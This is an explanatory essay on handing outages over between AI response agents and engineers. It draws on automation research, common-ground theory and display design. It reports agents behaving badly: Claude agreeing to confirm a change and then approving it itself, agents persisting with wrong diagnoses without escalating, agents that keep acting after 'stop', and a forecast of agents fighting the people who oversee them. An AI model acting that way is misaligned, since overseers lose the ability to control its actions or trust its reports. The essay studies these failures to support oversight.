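| The original fault | An expired credential, which makes 10% of payments fail | Errors from overloaded servers now fill the same logs |
| The agent's changes | It restored the old version and removed two groups | The change records also list changes by people and other programs |
| The present state | Eight groups have too much work, and 15% of payments fail | The graph shows the total but not each cause's share |
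| Whether the agent is still acting | It is waiting for new measurements before a third repair | An agent that is waiting looks like one that has stopped |

The 15% failure rate has two causes. Ten groups running at 85% of capacity do the work of 8.5 full groups, so the remaining eight can handle only 8 / 8.5 = 94% of it. One in ten of those payments then fails because of the credential, so 94% × 90% = 85% succeed. If the engineer puts the two groups back, failures drop to 10%. This only reverses the agent's mistake, though it looks like progress on the original fault.

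Undoing the first repair may be harder. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when AI speeds up coding, dozens of changes can separate the current version from the last good one, and a rollback may remove bug fixes and security patches along with the suspected fault. The engineer then has to work out which fixes and patches are missing.

It makes sense to settle first whether the agent is still acting, because another repair would put the other three answers out of date.

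### Tane's proposal and Hochstein's forecast

Boris Tane, who is building a company called Polylane around the idea, thinks agents should answer every alert first. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), he argues that alert limits, playbooks and on-call rotations exist to ration human attention. Attention is much less scarce for an agent, so it could investigate small irregularities that nobody would wake an engineer for, such as a queue that is slightly off its weekly pattern. In his design, the agent closes false alarms with its reasoning attached and tests several explanations for the real ones. It fixes what it can, often by writing a code change for an engineer to approve. It pages a person only for something "genuinely novel", and includes the evidence it has gathered.

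Parts of this already work. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first to failures in the company's build and test systems. One evening a colleague told the engineer on call that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. The engineer asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when somebody turned on a feature flag (a setting that enables new code) that morning. A missing test doesn't immediately harm customers, though, so mistakes in these systems usually do less harm than mistakes in production.

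Tane suggests that teams start with their noisiest alert. For two weeks, an agent with read-only access posts its triage before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often an engineer concludes something the agent didn't. This is an easy and sensible way to test triage. But everybody dismisses the noisiest alert without reading it, so an agent could do perfectly on it and still fail to recognise a problem it can't handle. The trial also includes no repairs, so it doesn't test handover after a failed repair.

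A day after Tane's essay, and partly in reply to it, Hochstein published his forecast of agents making a complex incident worse. He doubts that agents will always call for help before doing damage. People may join only when the agents page them or when somebody notices that something is very wrong. These responders then have to understand both the original fault and what the agents have done to the system, and he can imagine them fighting agents that keep trying to repair it.

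Hochstein gives no date or probability for this. He expects it because a controller able to handle many situations must itself be complex, which makes it hard to predict when it fails. He cites an OpenAI talk about security incidents in which agents pursued their goals in ways their human colleagues would not have expected. He also expects better models to be harder to predict, since more capable behaviour need not be more human. Engineers can reason about colleagues they have worked with for years, but that experience may not help much with an agent.

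Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognize a problem it can't solve. Escalation rules like AI Operator's may not help if the agent is confident in a wrong cause. Claude kept giving Palcuie the same wrong explanation of the broken cache, so at least in that case it didn't treat the problem as one it couldn't solve. A fixed limit on failed repairs doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, and it would have brought in the shop's engineer after the second failure. Relying on people to notice is risky, since in more than half of Yan's 30 episodes with coding agents they noticed only after the damage.

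### Bainbridge's argument

Tane wants to leave people the problems that agents can't solve. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is hard for the people. She was writing about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator took over when something went wrong.

Her argument starts with the designer, who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. Operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These include taking over in an emergency, which requires skills that people maintain by doing the routine work that is now automated. Operators also need those skills most in an emergency, because a process that its automatic controls couldn't handle probably requires unusual actions.

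Experienced operators could move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions. Inexperienced ones overshot and had to correct themselves, and Bainbridge expected formerly skilled operators to do the same after monitoring for a long time. These operators can't easily tell whether a strange reading means the plant is faulty or their last adjustment was wrong. The shop's engineer has the same difficulty with adjustments made by the agent.

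Knowledge also fades when people seldom use it, and Bainbridge thought they learned how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happened. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had gained before automation, which the next generation would not have. An engineer hired after agents have taken over most incidents might never get the experience that lets Palcuie recognise the cache outage.

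Even a skilled operator needs time to catch up. According to Bainbridge, operators who run a process by hand keep predictions and decisions about it in their heads, and some came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to build these up before taking control. That figure describes working habits, so it is a poor estimate of how long an engineer would need. Graphs and logs of the past hour should help the engineer catch up faster, but they don't show which explanations someone who had been there would already have ruled out.

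Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training. InfoQ (2026) reports that Uptime Labs, a company that runs simulated outages, applies the same argument to incident response, and adds that responders can lose context if they join only after the AI. Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and reported no experiment of her own, so estimating how much people lose requires other evidence.

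### How people perform when automation fails

Researchers say a person is out of the loop when they have stopped following an automated process and must rebuild their understanding of it before acting. Much of the evidence from real work comes from aviation. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a technical report for the research organisation MITRE, analyses accidents involving automation. In a later classification of 26 accidents and incidents from Gawron's work, 58% involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost awareness of the situation. In 27%, the crew were confused about what the automation was doing, and in 36% they had difficulty directing it. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some cases had several problems. The 36% figure doesn't match a whole number of cases out of 26, but it probably means nine or ten.

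All three problems could affect an engineer taking over from an agent. But the list includes only cases in which automation played a part and something went wrong. Because it omits flights on which automation prevented an accident, it can't show whether automation made flying more dangerous overall.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments comparing people doing the same task with more and less automation. More automation improved performance while it worked, but made performance worse when it failed. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 defence of the meta-analysis by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom had worked on it, calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

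The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
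| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These numbers show the direction and consistency of the effect, but not how many more mistakes people made or how much longer they took. Only five of the nine experiments with a breakdown found that more automation made people worse at taking over.

The penalty seemed much larger when automation went from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. In an outage, this would be the difference between an agent that suggests a cause and one that selects the repair. For this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this is weak evidence because only two of the six experiments that included the change appear to have measured performance after a breakdown.

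Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the automation found these conflicts and resolved them by moving one of the aircraft. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30. The students who had been making the decisions resolved the missed conflicts faster. Students in both groups caught fewer of the missed conflicts when they were more tired or had a heavier workload than usual, so an engineer woken by an agent during the night may also miss more problems.

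The main challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from a study of nuclear plant operators. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed operating crews in a full plant simulator. The crews' measured awareness rose with more automation, and they handled failures no worse. This matters because responders, like these crews, are professionals working on systems they know, while nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis used students or other novices.

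Wickens and colleagues raise several objections. The study had only eight crews, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The awareness test asked which measurements were important, but a crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Most importantly, the failure was in a valve, while the automation that helped the crews follow their procedures kept working.

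That last objection makes the nuclear study relevant to handovers in which an agent investigates correctly, changes nothing and calls an engineer. Such an agent also keeps working while the underlying system fails, and the study suggests that experts can cope well with this. Hochstein's scenario is different because the automation itself has made mistakes that people must find and undo. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex workplaces, and that they don't yet know whether the effect applies there.

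The students and the nuclear crews were also at their controls when the failure occurred. An on-call engineer may have been asleep or at dinner while an agent made its first three repairs, and so start out knowing nothing about the incident. The experiments may therefore underestimate how hard it is to take over from an agent.

### Should engineers keep their manual skills?

Experiments lasting a few hours can show that people lose track of a situation, but not that they lose skills over several years, so the dispute about skills rests mostly on arguments and comparisons with other industries.

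In their white paper, Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual skills that don't scale. Google expects AI to produce up to four times as many code changes, and if incidents grow at a similar rate, engineers can't handle them all by hand. The researchers want engineers to design the limits that agents work within, check the examples used to test agents, and govern how agents behave.

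Some manual skills can safely disappear. Reed notes that hardly any programmers still write assembly language, the low-level code that compilers now produce for them. If Google's gateway can move traffic more safely than an engineer typing commands, there is little reason to practise typing them. But unlike a compiler, AI Operator hands people a half-finished job during an emergency when it can't solve an incident. Google says it wants agents to handle routine incidents so that engineers can concentrate on new and complex ones, which Bainbridge thought needed the most practice.

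The engineers' new job may still require skill at investigating outages. Engineers who seldom do this may become worse at judging which repair ended an incident, which would make Google's tests of its agents less reliable because they depend on those judgments. Designing safeguards may keep engineers' understanding fresh, as Google claims, but the white paper gives no measurements of how well its engineers perform after a handover.

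In some outages, no agent is available. When Claude goes down, Palcuie has to repair it without Claude's help. The same could happen to any company whose agent depends on a model, network or login system that has failed. According to a summary on daily.dev, he warns that relying too heavily on AI could weaken engineers' skills and says companies should keep training them. He also suggests that cheaper engineering could lead to more complex software, and so to more incidents. That would support both Google's point about scale and his own about training.

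Reed wants engineers to keep a broad mental model of their systems so they can recognise when the AI's model is wrong. After his talk, an audience member asked how to get people to maintain skills they have handed to AI. He replied that companies are asking engineers to care about something while telling them they no longer need to. He hoped that engineers' experience of incidents would change the incentives, but he offered no specific remedy. That gap may be the weakest part of the case for practice.

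Sylvain Kalache, a former reliability engineer at LinkedIn who now works at Rootly, argues in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (2026) that routine incidents give responders a safe way to learn how their systems fail. He predicts that agents will reduce the average time to mitigate, while complex incidents will take much longer. The following invented figures show how both could happen.

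| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90 routine incidents | 30 minutes each | 5 minutes each |
| 10 complex incidents | 120 minutes each | 200 minutes each |
| Average of all 100 | 39 minutes | 24.5 minutes |

The average falls by 37% although complex incidents take two thirds longer. The company may be better off, because agents save 2,250 minutes on routine incidents and lose 800 on complex ones. But it loses overall if a minute of a complex outage costs more than about 2.8 times (2,250 / 800) as much as a minute of a routine one. This could easily happen if complex incidents take down the whole shop and routine ones affect a single feature.

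Nobody appears to have measured whether on-call engineers lose skill when agents take their routine incidents. Until somebody does, it seems reasonable to let engineers' skill at standard repairs fade but have them keep practising diagnosis, since even Google's design depends on people who can diagnose problems.

### What simulated outages can replace

Airlines face a similar problem with engine failures, which are so rare that a pilot may never experience one outside a simulator. Kalache notes that captains in the United States must have recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months, and he wants similar exercises for engineers. Rootly has worked with Uptime Labs on an exercise in which an engineer commands the response to an outage at a fictional online shop, while language models play the chief executive and customer support. Kalache therefore has a commercial interest in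 simulations, although his argument doesn't depend on it.

Simulator training has limits in aviation too. Kalache's own example is TransAsia Airways Flight 235, which lost power in one engine shortly after takeoff in 2015. The crew misidentified the problem, and the aircraft crashed 117 seconds after the first warning, although it could have flown on the other engine. Airline crews normally rehearse this kind of failure, so practice evidently doesn't guarantee that they will recognise it.

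Bainbridge wrote that a very simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. To learn to recognise faults from changes over time, they need a simulator that also changes over time. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies and practising with rare faults that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't.

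Engineers can therefore learn to coordinate, communicate and search for evidence under pressure from an invented online shop, but they won't learn that their own payment service fails when a particular cache is empty. For that they need to work with their own systems, which is why Reed also recommends game days and chaos engineering, exercises in which a team deliberately causes failures to practise dealing with them. Replaying the company's past outages should also help, though only with faults that have already occurred.

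Ralph Bird of PagerDuty thinks engineers don't yet have anything as good as a flight simulator. In *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?*, Bird (2026) points out that real incidents don't repeat neatly, and that the ways they go wrong change whenever an agent gains a new ability. A year-old exercise may prepare engineers for mistakes the agent no longer makes.

Most exercises begin with an alert, but an engineer who works with agents also needs to practise joining late. A team could start an exercise half an hour into a simulated outage, after an agent has made three changes, one of them harmful. The trainer would measure how long the engineer took to find the harmful change and to check whether the agent was about to make another.

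Bainbridge's other suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. A company could do this by having engineers investigate some minor incidents before they see the agent's findings. Customers might wait longer for those repairs, so the company would have to choose incidents in which a delay does little harm. The engineers would get practice on the real system, including parts that a simulator's designers overlooked.

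## Common ground between responders and agents

During an outage, an engineer who knows a system thoroughly can still do harm by not knowing what a colleague is doing to it. One responder might restart a database while another is copying data out of it. People avoid most such conflicts by saying what they are doing and noticing when somebody seems to have missed something. An agent that joins the response has to do its share of this work or leave it to the people.

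### What joint work requires

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to other kinds of joint activity, in which people intend to work together and each person's actions depend on the others'. Woods was one of its four authors, and it was published as a book chapter in 2005.

Joint activity begins with what the chapter calls the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to help coordinate. Suppose Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and plans to follow Alice's car. If nobody has told Alice, she may drive through a light just before it changes and lose him. If Bob isn't sure she has agreed and she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and stop following her. Once they have agreed, Alice drives more slowly than she would like, and each must tell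 the other before leaving the convoy.

People who work together also need to predict one another's actions reasonably well and redirect one another when conditions change. Both depend on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and know they share. Common ground lets an engineer type "rolling back" into a chat channel without explaining what, why or how.

Common ground includes what people knew beforehand, what has happened since they started and what they can see now. A response agent has good access to the present, because it can query every graph and log. It has less access to shared history, as Palcuie found with the broken cache. It can also lose track of a long incident, including its own earlier actions. To prevent this, *STAIR* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent built to respond to cyberattacks a separate record of affected machines, attacks and responses,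 which the agent updates after every action. The agent scored about 10% higher than the strongest alternative on simulated attacks, though other parts of the design may explain some of the gain.

### When silence looks like agreement

Klein and colleagues think that no set of procedures can stop people from losing common ground, so teams have to keep noticing and repairing the loss. The same kind of breakdown recurred in the cases they examined, including a flight from Dallas to Miami.

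After takeoff, the airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and the air traffic controllers. The dispatcher then turned to about 30 other aircraft. When the flight reached the next control centre, a controller there rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on the old one. The captain accepted this, assuming the controller knew about the storms, but the controller had incomplete weather information for that area. The storms trapped the aircraft to their south, where it circled until fuel ran low and the crew decided to fly through the weather to Miami.

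The misunderstanding between the captain and the controller had four steps:

1. The captain believed that the controller knew about the storms.
2. The controller didn't know, and didn't realise there was anything to find out.
3. The controller therefore asked no questions.
4. The captain took the lack of questions as a sign that the controller knew.

From then on, each new remark seems to fit the mistaken belief, until something happens that makes no sense. The chapter calls this moment a coordination surprise. An automation surprise can arise in the same way when one of the parties is a machine.

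At the online shop, a responder might agree by phone that the database team will switch to a backup database at 9:40. The agent reads the chat channel but cannot hear the call, so it has no reason to ask about a switch. At 9:41 it reports that database connections have dropped. The responder assumes the agent has accounted for the planned switch and must have found a separate fault, so two engineers go looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

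The same thing can happen in the other direction, when an agent posts that it has taken a server out of service and carries on as if everyone had read the message. Clark's "joint action ladder" explains why this is risky. The recipient of a message has to notice it, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. Someone who acts on a message has presumably read it, but a sender can't assume that a delivered message has been understood.

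An agent's acknowledgement can be misleading for the same reason. In the translation incident that Reed describes, Claude agreed to confirm before changing the text, then gave itself approval. The same reply from a human colleague would have been fairly good evidence that they understood the request.

Klein and colleagues doubt that having the recipient repeat a message back helps much, because people seldom repeat details that seem clear to them. Klein once asked an assistant to send a colleague the "presentation" he had given in Scotland. She sent the slides but not the handouts for an exercise, because she took "presentation" to mean the slides. They conclude that Klein should have explained the purpose, which was for the colleague to run the same session in Vienna.

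Explaining the purpose of an instruction should help with agents too. "Get payments working without losing queued orders" gives an agent more information than "restart checkout". Repeating instructions back may work better with an agent than with a busy person, because software can require the agent to restate every instruction, even those that seem clear. Somebody still has to read the restatement, so it makes most sense before a risky change.

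### The ten challenges

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) turned the theory into requirements for machines. The table applies those requirements to the response agents of late 2026. The verdicts are rough because nobody appears to have tested these agents against the requirements.

| Challenge | What it requires in an outage | Current agents |
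|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic Compact | Accept a role and give warning when unable to fill it | Meet in part |
| 2. Adequate models | Follow what responders intend and whether they are in trouble | Meet in part |
| 3. Predictability | Behave as colleagues expect, and anticipate them | Mostly fail |
| 4. Directability | Change course when told to | Meet in part |
| 5. Status and intentions | Make current and upcoming actions obvious | Meet in part |
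| 6. Interpreting signals | Understand colleagues' messages and other cues | Meet for text, mostly fail otherwise |
| 7. Goal negotiation | Discuss and change goals as the situation changes | Meet in part |
| 8. Collaboration | Treat plans as provisional and revise them with others | Best agents meet |
| 9. Attention management | Point people to what matters without swamping them | Mostly fail |
| 10. Cost control | Keep the work of coordinating low | Meet in part |

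Agents have improved most since 2004 at interpreting signals. The paper reported that few agents were designed to read their human colleagues' signals with much understanding. A language-model agent can read "hold off, the database team is about to switch over" and usually grasp what it should do. But the paper also called for machines that understand pauses and changes of pace. In an incident channel, ten minutes of silence might mean that an engineer is concentrating, has lost the connection or has fallen asleep. An agent that runs only when a message or alert arrives won't respond to silence unless its designers add a timer.

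Predictability has improved least and may have worsened. *Ten challenges* warned that making agents more adaptable could make them less predictable, and that people trust simple machines more readily than complex ones. Hochstein makes much the same argument about today's models. A team can get used to an agent's habits, but they may change with the next model.

Attention management matters most when responders are overloaded. During one army exercise, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check. Posting information on a shared screen or in an incident channel likewise doesn't show who has taken it in. Simple alarms are a poor substitute for judgment, since those with fixed thresholds tend to go off too early or too late. Google's alert system manages attention much better than the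 assistant in Reed's Slack example.

An agent should also warn people when it is close to the limit of what it can do. An agent that is confident in a wrong diagnosis won't give this warning, which is why agents only partly meet the Basic Compact.

The paper predicted that agents might eventually join teams the way a young child or a novice can, taking language literally and missing nuance. That prediction fits current agents poorly. Claude connected 22-image requests to a batch of fraudulent accounts within seconds, which no novice would do. However, most novices would understand that "confirm with me" doesn't mean "confirm with yourself".

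### Can a responder redirect an agent?

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, identify two basic features that designers should include from the start. People should be able to see what a machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they need to.

Reed says that automation can act by itself, and people authorize it to, but a responder can't ask what it is paying attention to or tell it to look at something more urgent. This fairly describes most scripts, but it is too strong for current response agents, since engineers can follow AI Operator's reasoning and redirect it.

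The answers and redirections may not be reliable. When an engineer asks an agent what it is looking at, the model writes an answer that may omit something or describe only what the main agent is doing while four sub-agents do other things. A list of the queries and commands the agent has run is better evidence.

The wording of a question matters as well. Klein and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which fuel was leaking from one wing. The captain suspected a faulty gauge and asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he was managing to keep it level and assumed the others knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. An engineer who asks an agent whether a rollback went well could likewise get an honest but misleading yes if the command finished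 without errors but payments were still failing.

Anyone can try to redirect an agent by typing a new instruction, but it doesn't always work, as Yan's episodes with coding agents showed. Reed himself complains that when he tells an AI it is wrong, it agrees and offers something worse.

New instructions also take time to reach every agent. Suppose an agent has four sub-agents that check for new instructions only between steps, and each step lasts up to two minutes. After the engineer types "stop", a sub-agent could keep working for almost two minutes, even though the main agent has already replied that it is stopping.

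Experiences like this help to explain what Reed calls the animacy paradox, an observation from Woods's work on automation. During an incident, an automated system can seem like a creature with a will of its own. Responders want to know what it is doing, which step it is on and why it won't stop. Afterwards they read the script and find that the system did exactly what its code specified, so it looks like a deterministic machine again. The machine is the same both times, but during the incident people have little time and don't know how things will end.

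The paradox can make reviews of outages unfair. A reviewer who has the complete log may decide that the engineer should have seen the next action coming, when the engineer saw only a few lines of it while the phone kept ringing. An agent built on a language model might also act differently if given the same outage again, even though its log can make each step look inevitable. A fair reviewer would ask what the engineer could see at each moment and what else the agent might have done.

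### The work of coordinating an outage

Responders had trouble keeping common ground even before agents arrived. Laura Maguire studied how they maintain common ground for her doctorate at Ohio State University. Her *Controlling the cognitive costs of coordination during incident response* describes two summers working alongside incident teams at IBM, observing them, interviewing people and analysing chat transcripts. She eventually examined 62 incidents at four organisations over three years, according to *The Secret Lives of SREs* (Maguire, 2020).

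Her 2019 article in ACM Queue opens with an outage that shows how quickly coordination begins. At 9:22 a.m. a user asked in a community channel whether others were getting errors, and an engineer opened an incident. A minute later, five responders were checking logs and dashboards. In under seven minutes, responders proposed eight explanations and investigated and discarded five. Within ten minutes, ten responders had joined, contacted the support teams of three other services, and were keeping thousands of users informed.

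Every person who joins an outage response makes work for those already there. To bring in one expert, a responder has to realise that the team needs help, work out which skill is missing, find out who has it and is available, contact that person and wait. The responder also has to prepare a briefing, grant access to the right tools and perhaps fix audio problems. Nobody notices these tasks on a quiet day, but in a fast-moving outage they take up time needed for diagnosis.

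Companies usually assign coordination to an incident commander. Maguire accepts that this can work well in routine incidents, but argues that the commander becomes a bottleneck as an outage escalates. The commander has to follow the technical details to anticipate what comes next while also directing people. If eight people join over 40 minutes and each needs three minutes of the commander's time to catch up, the briefings alone take 24 of the 40 minutes.

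A single chat channel can become a burden too. At IBM, several hundred people might watch one, which let them see when their help would be needed, much as NASA flight controllers listen in on one another's conversations. But the large audience distracted the core team, who sometimes moved to private channels to think, and everyone else then lost track of their progress. Reviews afterwards often treat this as a breach of procedure, but Maguire sees it as a sensible response to an overloaded main channel, and would rather help small groups work separately and report back.

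When responders diagnose an outage in private channels, an agent that follows only the official channel will miss the discussion, and its summary may look complete to people who also missed it.

In the incidents that went well, responders shared the work of coordination. *Adaptive Choreography & other tales of the secret lives of SREs* (Maguire, 2020) gives the example of a responder who says "I'm checking the logs". The others then know that the responder has taken on that task, and the commander doesn't have to assign it. Maguire's *How Many Is Too Much?* concludes that incident command should be "A role, not THE role".

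She watched responders work, so her evidence about what they do is strong. Her evidence on whether commanders slow down repairs is weaker, because she didn't compare similar outages with and without a commander. By 2020 she also led research at Jeli, a company that sold incident-management software. Her fieldwork predates response agents, but she noticed that coordination tools shift work onto people, who have to configure them, keep up with their changes and work around their limits. She remarks that a team might have reservations about a human colleague who needed that much attention.

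### Do agents manage incidents yet?

An agent could take over those eight briefings, and Hochstein expects agents to be very good at them. But in February 2026 he argued on Surfing Complexity that the products then on sale automated diagnosis and repair, and that none he knew of attempted incident management. By that he meant making sure responders know what is happening and who is pursuing which explanation. For example, the team that owns an overloaded database can tell that the queries have changed, but only the team sending them can explain why, so somebody has to bring the two teams together.

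Hochstein thinks a summary on request is not enough because it goes out of date quickly. In Maguire's opening example, a summary written at minute three could have listed explanations that responders had ruled out by minute seven. Someone working from that summary would have been investigating an explanation others had already rejected. A good incident manager notices when someone is working from outdated information, without being asked. Hochstein argues that to do the same, an agent would need a model of what each responder currently believes.

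His description of the market is now out of date. In December, NeuBird introduced an agent that it says acts as incident commander. At Google, according to Malesevic and Heiser, agents monitor chat, video and tracking documents during an incident and consolidate what they find, so nobody has to request each summary. Google also requires its agents to be able to explain which options they considered and rejected. This could be very useful to a responder who joins late and can see the current graphs but not which explanations others have ruled out. Malesevic and Heiser report no measurements of whether responders end up better informed, and responders benefit from an up-to-date document only if they read it.

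*ActionNex* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's "virtual outage manager" for the Azure cloud, where a large outage can involve hundreds of responders and last for days. The system follows group chats, alerts, status records and transcripts of the conference call, and extracts "critical events", changes that matter to the response, such as a fault spreading or a repair finishing. It compares the current situation with playbooks and past outages, then recommends the next action for a particular role and stage. People decide whether to carry it out.

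In one outage, overheating had shut down some storage equipment. At 4:19 someone on the conference call reported that cooling was back and temperatures were stabilising. At 4:22 ActionNex recommended powering the equipment up in a controlled sequence. By 4:37 the responders had begun to do so, though they may already have been planning it before the recommendation.

The team tested ActionNex by replaying records of real outages and comparing its recommendations with what people had done. About 71% of its recommendations matched a human action, and it recommended about 53% of the actions people took. The team used five of the dataset's eight outages to build the system's memory, which left only three for the test. Models from the same family produced the recommendations and judged the matches, which may have inflated the results.

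ActionNex recommended 361 actions across the eight outages, or about 45 per outage. If 71% of them matched actions people took, responders would have to read and set aside about 13 unmatched recommendations per outage. Lin and colleagues say that most of the unmatched ones were still reasonable. ActionNex matched the fewest human actions early in an outage, when it had little information, but its recommendations then were more often right. Making few recommendations at the start may be helpful, since responders have the least time to read then.

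ActionNex scores well when it recommends what responders were already about to do, so matching human behaviour doesn't show that its advice helped. The team is piloting it in production and reports positive early feedback, but hasn't yet measured its effect on time to mitigate.

ActionNex meets part of Hochstein's requirement. It picks up the theories, decisions and responsibilities that people mention, and it records recent actions to avoid recommending conflicting ones. It tracks the state of the outage but keeps no separate record of what each responder believes about it.

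An agent may not always need to work out what each person knows. Human commanders repair a lot of common ground by routine, for example by announcing every change of plan to everyone affected. An agent that had learned this habit from past cases could have prompted somebody to tell the Miami flight's next controller about the storms. The habit would have helped less if the controller had received the message but misunderstood it.

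## Ways to keep responders informed of what the agent is doing

Even an agent that announces every change can leave responders uninformed if its announcements come too late or get lost among hundreds of routine messages. To address this problem in cockpits, Woods and Sarter ended their 1998 report by recommending displays that show changes as well as the current setting, and what should happen next and when. They also wanted pilots to be able to spot something abnormal at a glance, without combining separate values in their heads.

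Woods and Sarter's example of a good display was the moving map, which shows where the aircraft is and where it is going in one picture. The labels for the autopilot's mode were much worse at keeping pilots informed. One pilot complained that changes were easy to miss unless you stared at the display, and they doubted that telling pilots to look harder would help.

Woods and Sarter wanted displays to have observability, which they distinguished from the data merely being available somewhere. A display is observable if it helps people notice things they weren't looking for. Software engineers use "observability" to mean having good logs, measurements and traces, which is closer to what Woods and Sarter meant by availability.

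A full log of an agent's work has plenty of data but provides little observability in this sense. Suppose the agent at the online shop and its sub-agents make 320 tool calls in ten minutes. If the same share of their calls only read data as for the Kiro triage agent, about 310 are reads, and an engineer has to find the other ten in a log that gives every call a line. The log doesn't show what the agent will do next, and only someone who knows the agent's habits could tell that a line was unusual. The log is still valuable for checking a particular claim or reviewing the outage the next day.

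A better display might show that the agent switched from investigating to changing production at 9:41, and that it will restore the old checkout software at 9:44. It might also compare the agent's activity with its normal pattern. During the memory leak described earlier, engineers would have seen 144 restarts a day instead of the usual 29, while customers still noticed nothing.

Woods and Sarter proposed these principles but did not test displays that followed them. They also warned that feedback can easily become excessive. For example, a sound that plays whenever the autopilot adjusts the aircraft's trim would soon become annoying. They preferred a signal that the automation was struggling or nearing its limits, and they advised against adding a new alarm after each incident because crews would then have more signals than they could follow.

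### Six designs and how they fail

| Design | What it shows | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The next change and its expected effect | Before the change | Everyone on the incident |
| Linked evidence | The query or graph behind each claim | With the claim | Whoever has to act on it |
| Agent labels | Which messages and changes came from an agent | Always | Responders, reviewers and other agents |
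| Live reasoning | The agent's steps, findings and current hypothesis | Continuously | The engineer supervising it |
| Unprompted updates | What has changed since the last update | When the situation changes | The commander and anyone affected |
| Handover brief | Findings, changes made, present state, open questions | On escalation | The engineer taking over |

Advance notice gives responders a chance to object. Google requires every tool that its agents use on production systems to offer a dry run, which predicts the result of a change and how much of the system it would affect. The agent can then announce the tool's prediction instead of a prediction generated by the model.

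Giving notice before a correct rollback prolongs the outage. If the shop takes 100 payments a minute and one in ten is failing, waiting three minutes means 30 more failed payments. Suppose a wrong rollback would make 1,000 payments fail. If the notice lets somebody stop a wrong rollback in one of every 20 attempts, it saves an average of 50 payments per attempt, which is more than the wait loses. At one in 50 it saves only 20, and the agent should act at once. Notice also doesn't help if nobody reads it, because an agent that proceeds after three minutes without a reply is treating silence as agreement.

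Links let responders check the agent's claims, but a link to a real page can still be irrelevant. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent that commented on 232 incident tickets at AWS over 17 weeks, for a team of eight on-call engineers. In one incident, caused by an undocumented internal library, the agent found a loosely related page about dependency problems. The page didn't help much, and the engineer solved the problem by intuition. Links to graphs should open the same query over the same period the agent read, because a live graph may have changed since then.

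Labels matter most when agents use people's credentials. If the agent removes two groups of servers under an engineer's name, whoever takes over will ask that engineer about a change the engineer knows nothing about. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say Google gives each agent its own identity and keeps a permanent record of its actions. That identity doesn't show whether the agent acted alone, so a good label would also name anyone who approved the change. Labels become unreliable when people paste an agent's text into the channel as their own.

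Other agents need the labels too. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because doing so can lead it to settle on a bad solution. The Kiro team had a related problem with a store of engineers' corrections. When sessions ended early, the software saved raw ticket comments there, and later sessions treated them as operational guidance. The team now validates each entry and prunes the store every night.

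Showing an agent's reasoning as it works is useful only if someone is watching and can act on what they see. Woods and Sarter argued that people who can see a machine's reasoning but can't redirect it may know what is wrong with its solution but have no option except to take over completely. They would then have to start partway through a worsening situation, without the machine's help.

Unprompted updates save responders from having to ask what the agent is doing. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes Vigil, an on-call support agent at the cloud provider Volcano Engine that offers answers without waiting for a question. Its developers want to extend it to run diagnostics, and mention a trade-off between replying quickly and reasoning for longer. During an outage, an update may be wrong if the agent posts it early, or useless if the agent waits too long. Tying updates to events, such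 as a failed repair or a discarded hypothesis, should produce fewer messages than posting every five minutes, but then responders can't tell whether a silent agent has crashed or just has no news. If each update gives the time of the next one, a missed update warns responders that the agent may have crashed.

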